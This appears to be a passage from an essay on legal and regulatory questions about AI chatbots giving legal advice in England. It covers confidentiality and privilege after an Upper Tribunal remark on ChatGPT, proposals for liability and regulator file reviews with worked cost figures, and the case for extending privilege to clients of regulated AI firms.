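In England, the strongest warning comes from the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). An immigration adviser, Tahir Mohammed, had used ChatGPT to improve his draft emails to clients and to summarise Home Office decision letters. The tribunal said that pasting such text into an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places the information in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It contrasted ChatGPT with closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

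*Thinking Of Uploading Your Legal Papers To ChatGPT?* (Heron, 2026) explains that the remarks are a warning and not a binding ruling, because they came in a hearing about professional conduct and not in a dispute over privilege. They are also technically imprecise, since ChatGPT is not open-source software and pasting a letter into it does not publish the letter on the internet. The useful distinction is between services that may keep, train on or disclose what users type and services whose contracts forbid it. Heron adds that the SRA, in its August warning notice, looks at these safeguards and not at the product's name or whether someone pays for it.

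Advice that the dismissed worker got straight from a chatbot would probably not be privileged. Legal 500's *Is Legal Advice Developed By Or With An AI System Legally Privileged?* (2026) concludes that English law has no separate AI privilege, but that lawyers should still be able to use AI as a supervised subordinate. She might have a better claim to litigation privilege, which covers confidential documents made mainly for a court case and does not require a lawyer. But if the Upper Tribunal is right that ChatGPT is public, her conversations with it would not be confidential enough to qualify.

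### Extending the protections

Lawmakers could require chatbot providers that offer legal advice to carry insurance, answer to an ombudsman and accept a duty of care that their terms cannot exclude. The New York bill on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals would let users sue. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not compensate someone who turned down a good settlement.

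New rights to compensation will not change providers' behaviour much if clients still notice only 10% of mistakes. Courts could multiply damages to make up for the mistakes that nobody finds. On the earlier figures, a provider would then have to pay £400,000 for a £20,000 loss, which could ruin a small firm over one honest error.

Finding more of the mistakes would be fairer. Suppose a regulator reviewed a random 10% of a provider's files, spotted 70% of the harmful mistakes in them and told the clients. Clients would then learn of about 16% of mistakes, including those they noticed themselves. If half the claims succeeded, a £20,000 mistake would cost the provider about £1,630 on average, so the £1,500 check would be worth doing. At the legal aid rate of £117 a file, the reviews would add about £12 to the cost of each case.

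Privilege is harder to extend to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with a lawyer or doctor. The argument for this is that people need to be frank to get good advice, and many now turn to AI first. The legal scholar Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, objects that privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline. Privilege also keeps relevant evidence from courts, so the public should get something in return.

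A regulated AI firm could meet most of Robbins's objection, because it has duties to its clients and could lose its licence. Extending privilege to its clients would be a smaller step than protecting every chatbot conversation about the law. It would also give the dismissed worker a reason to choose such a firm over a free chatbot, and she could check whether the firm has a licence even though she can't judge the quality of its advice.
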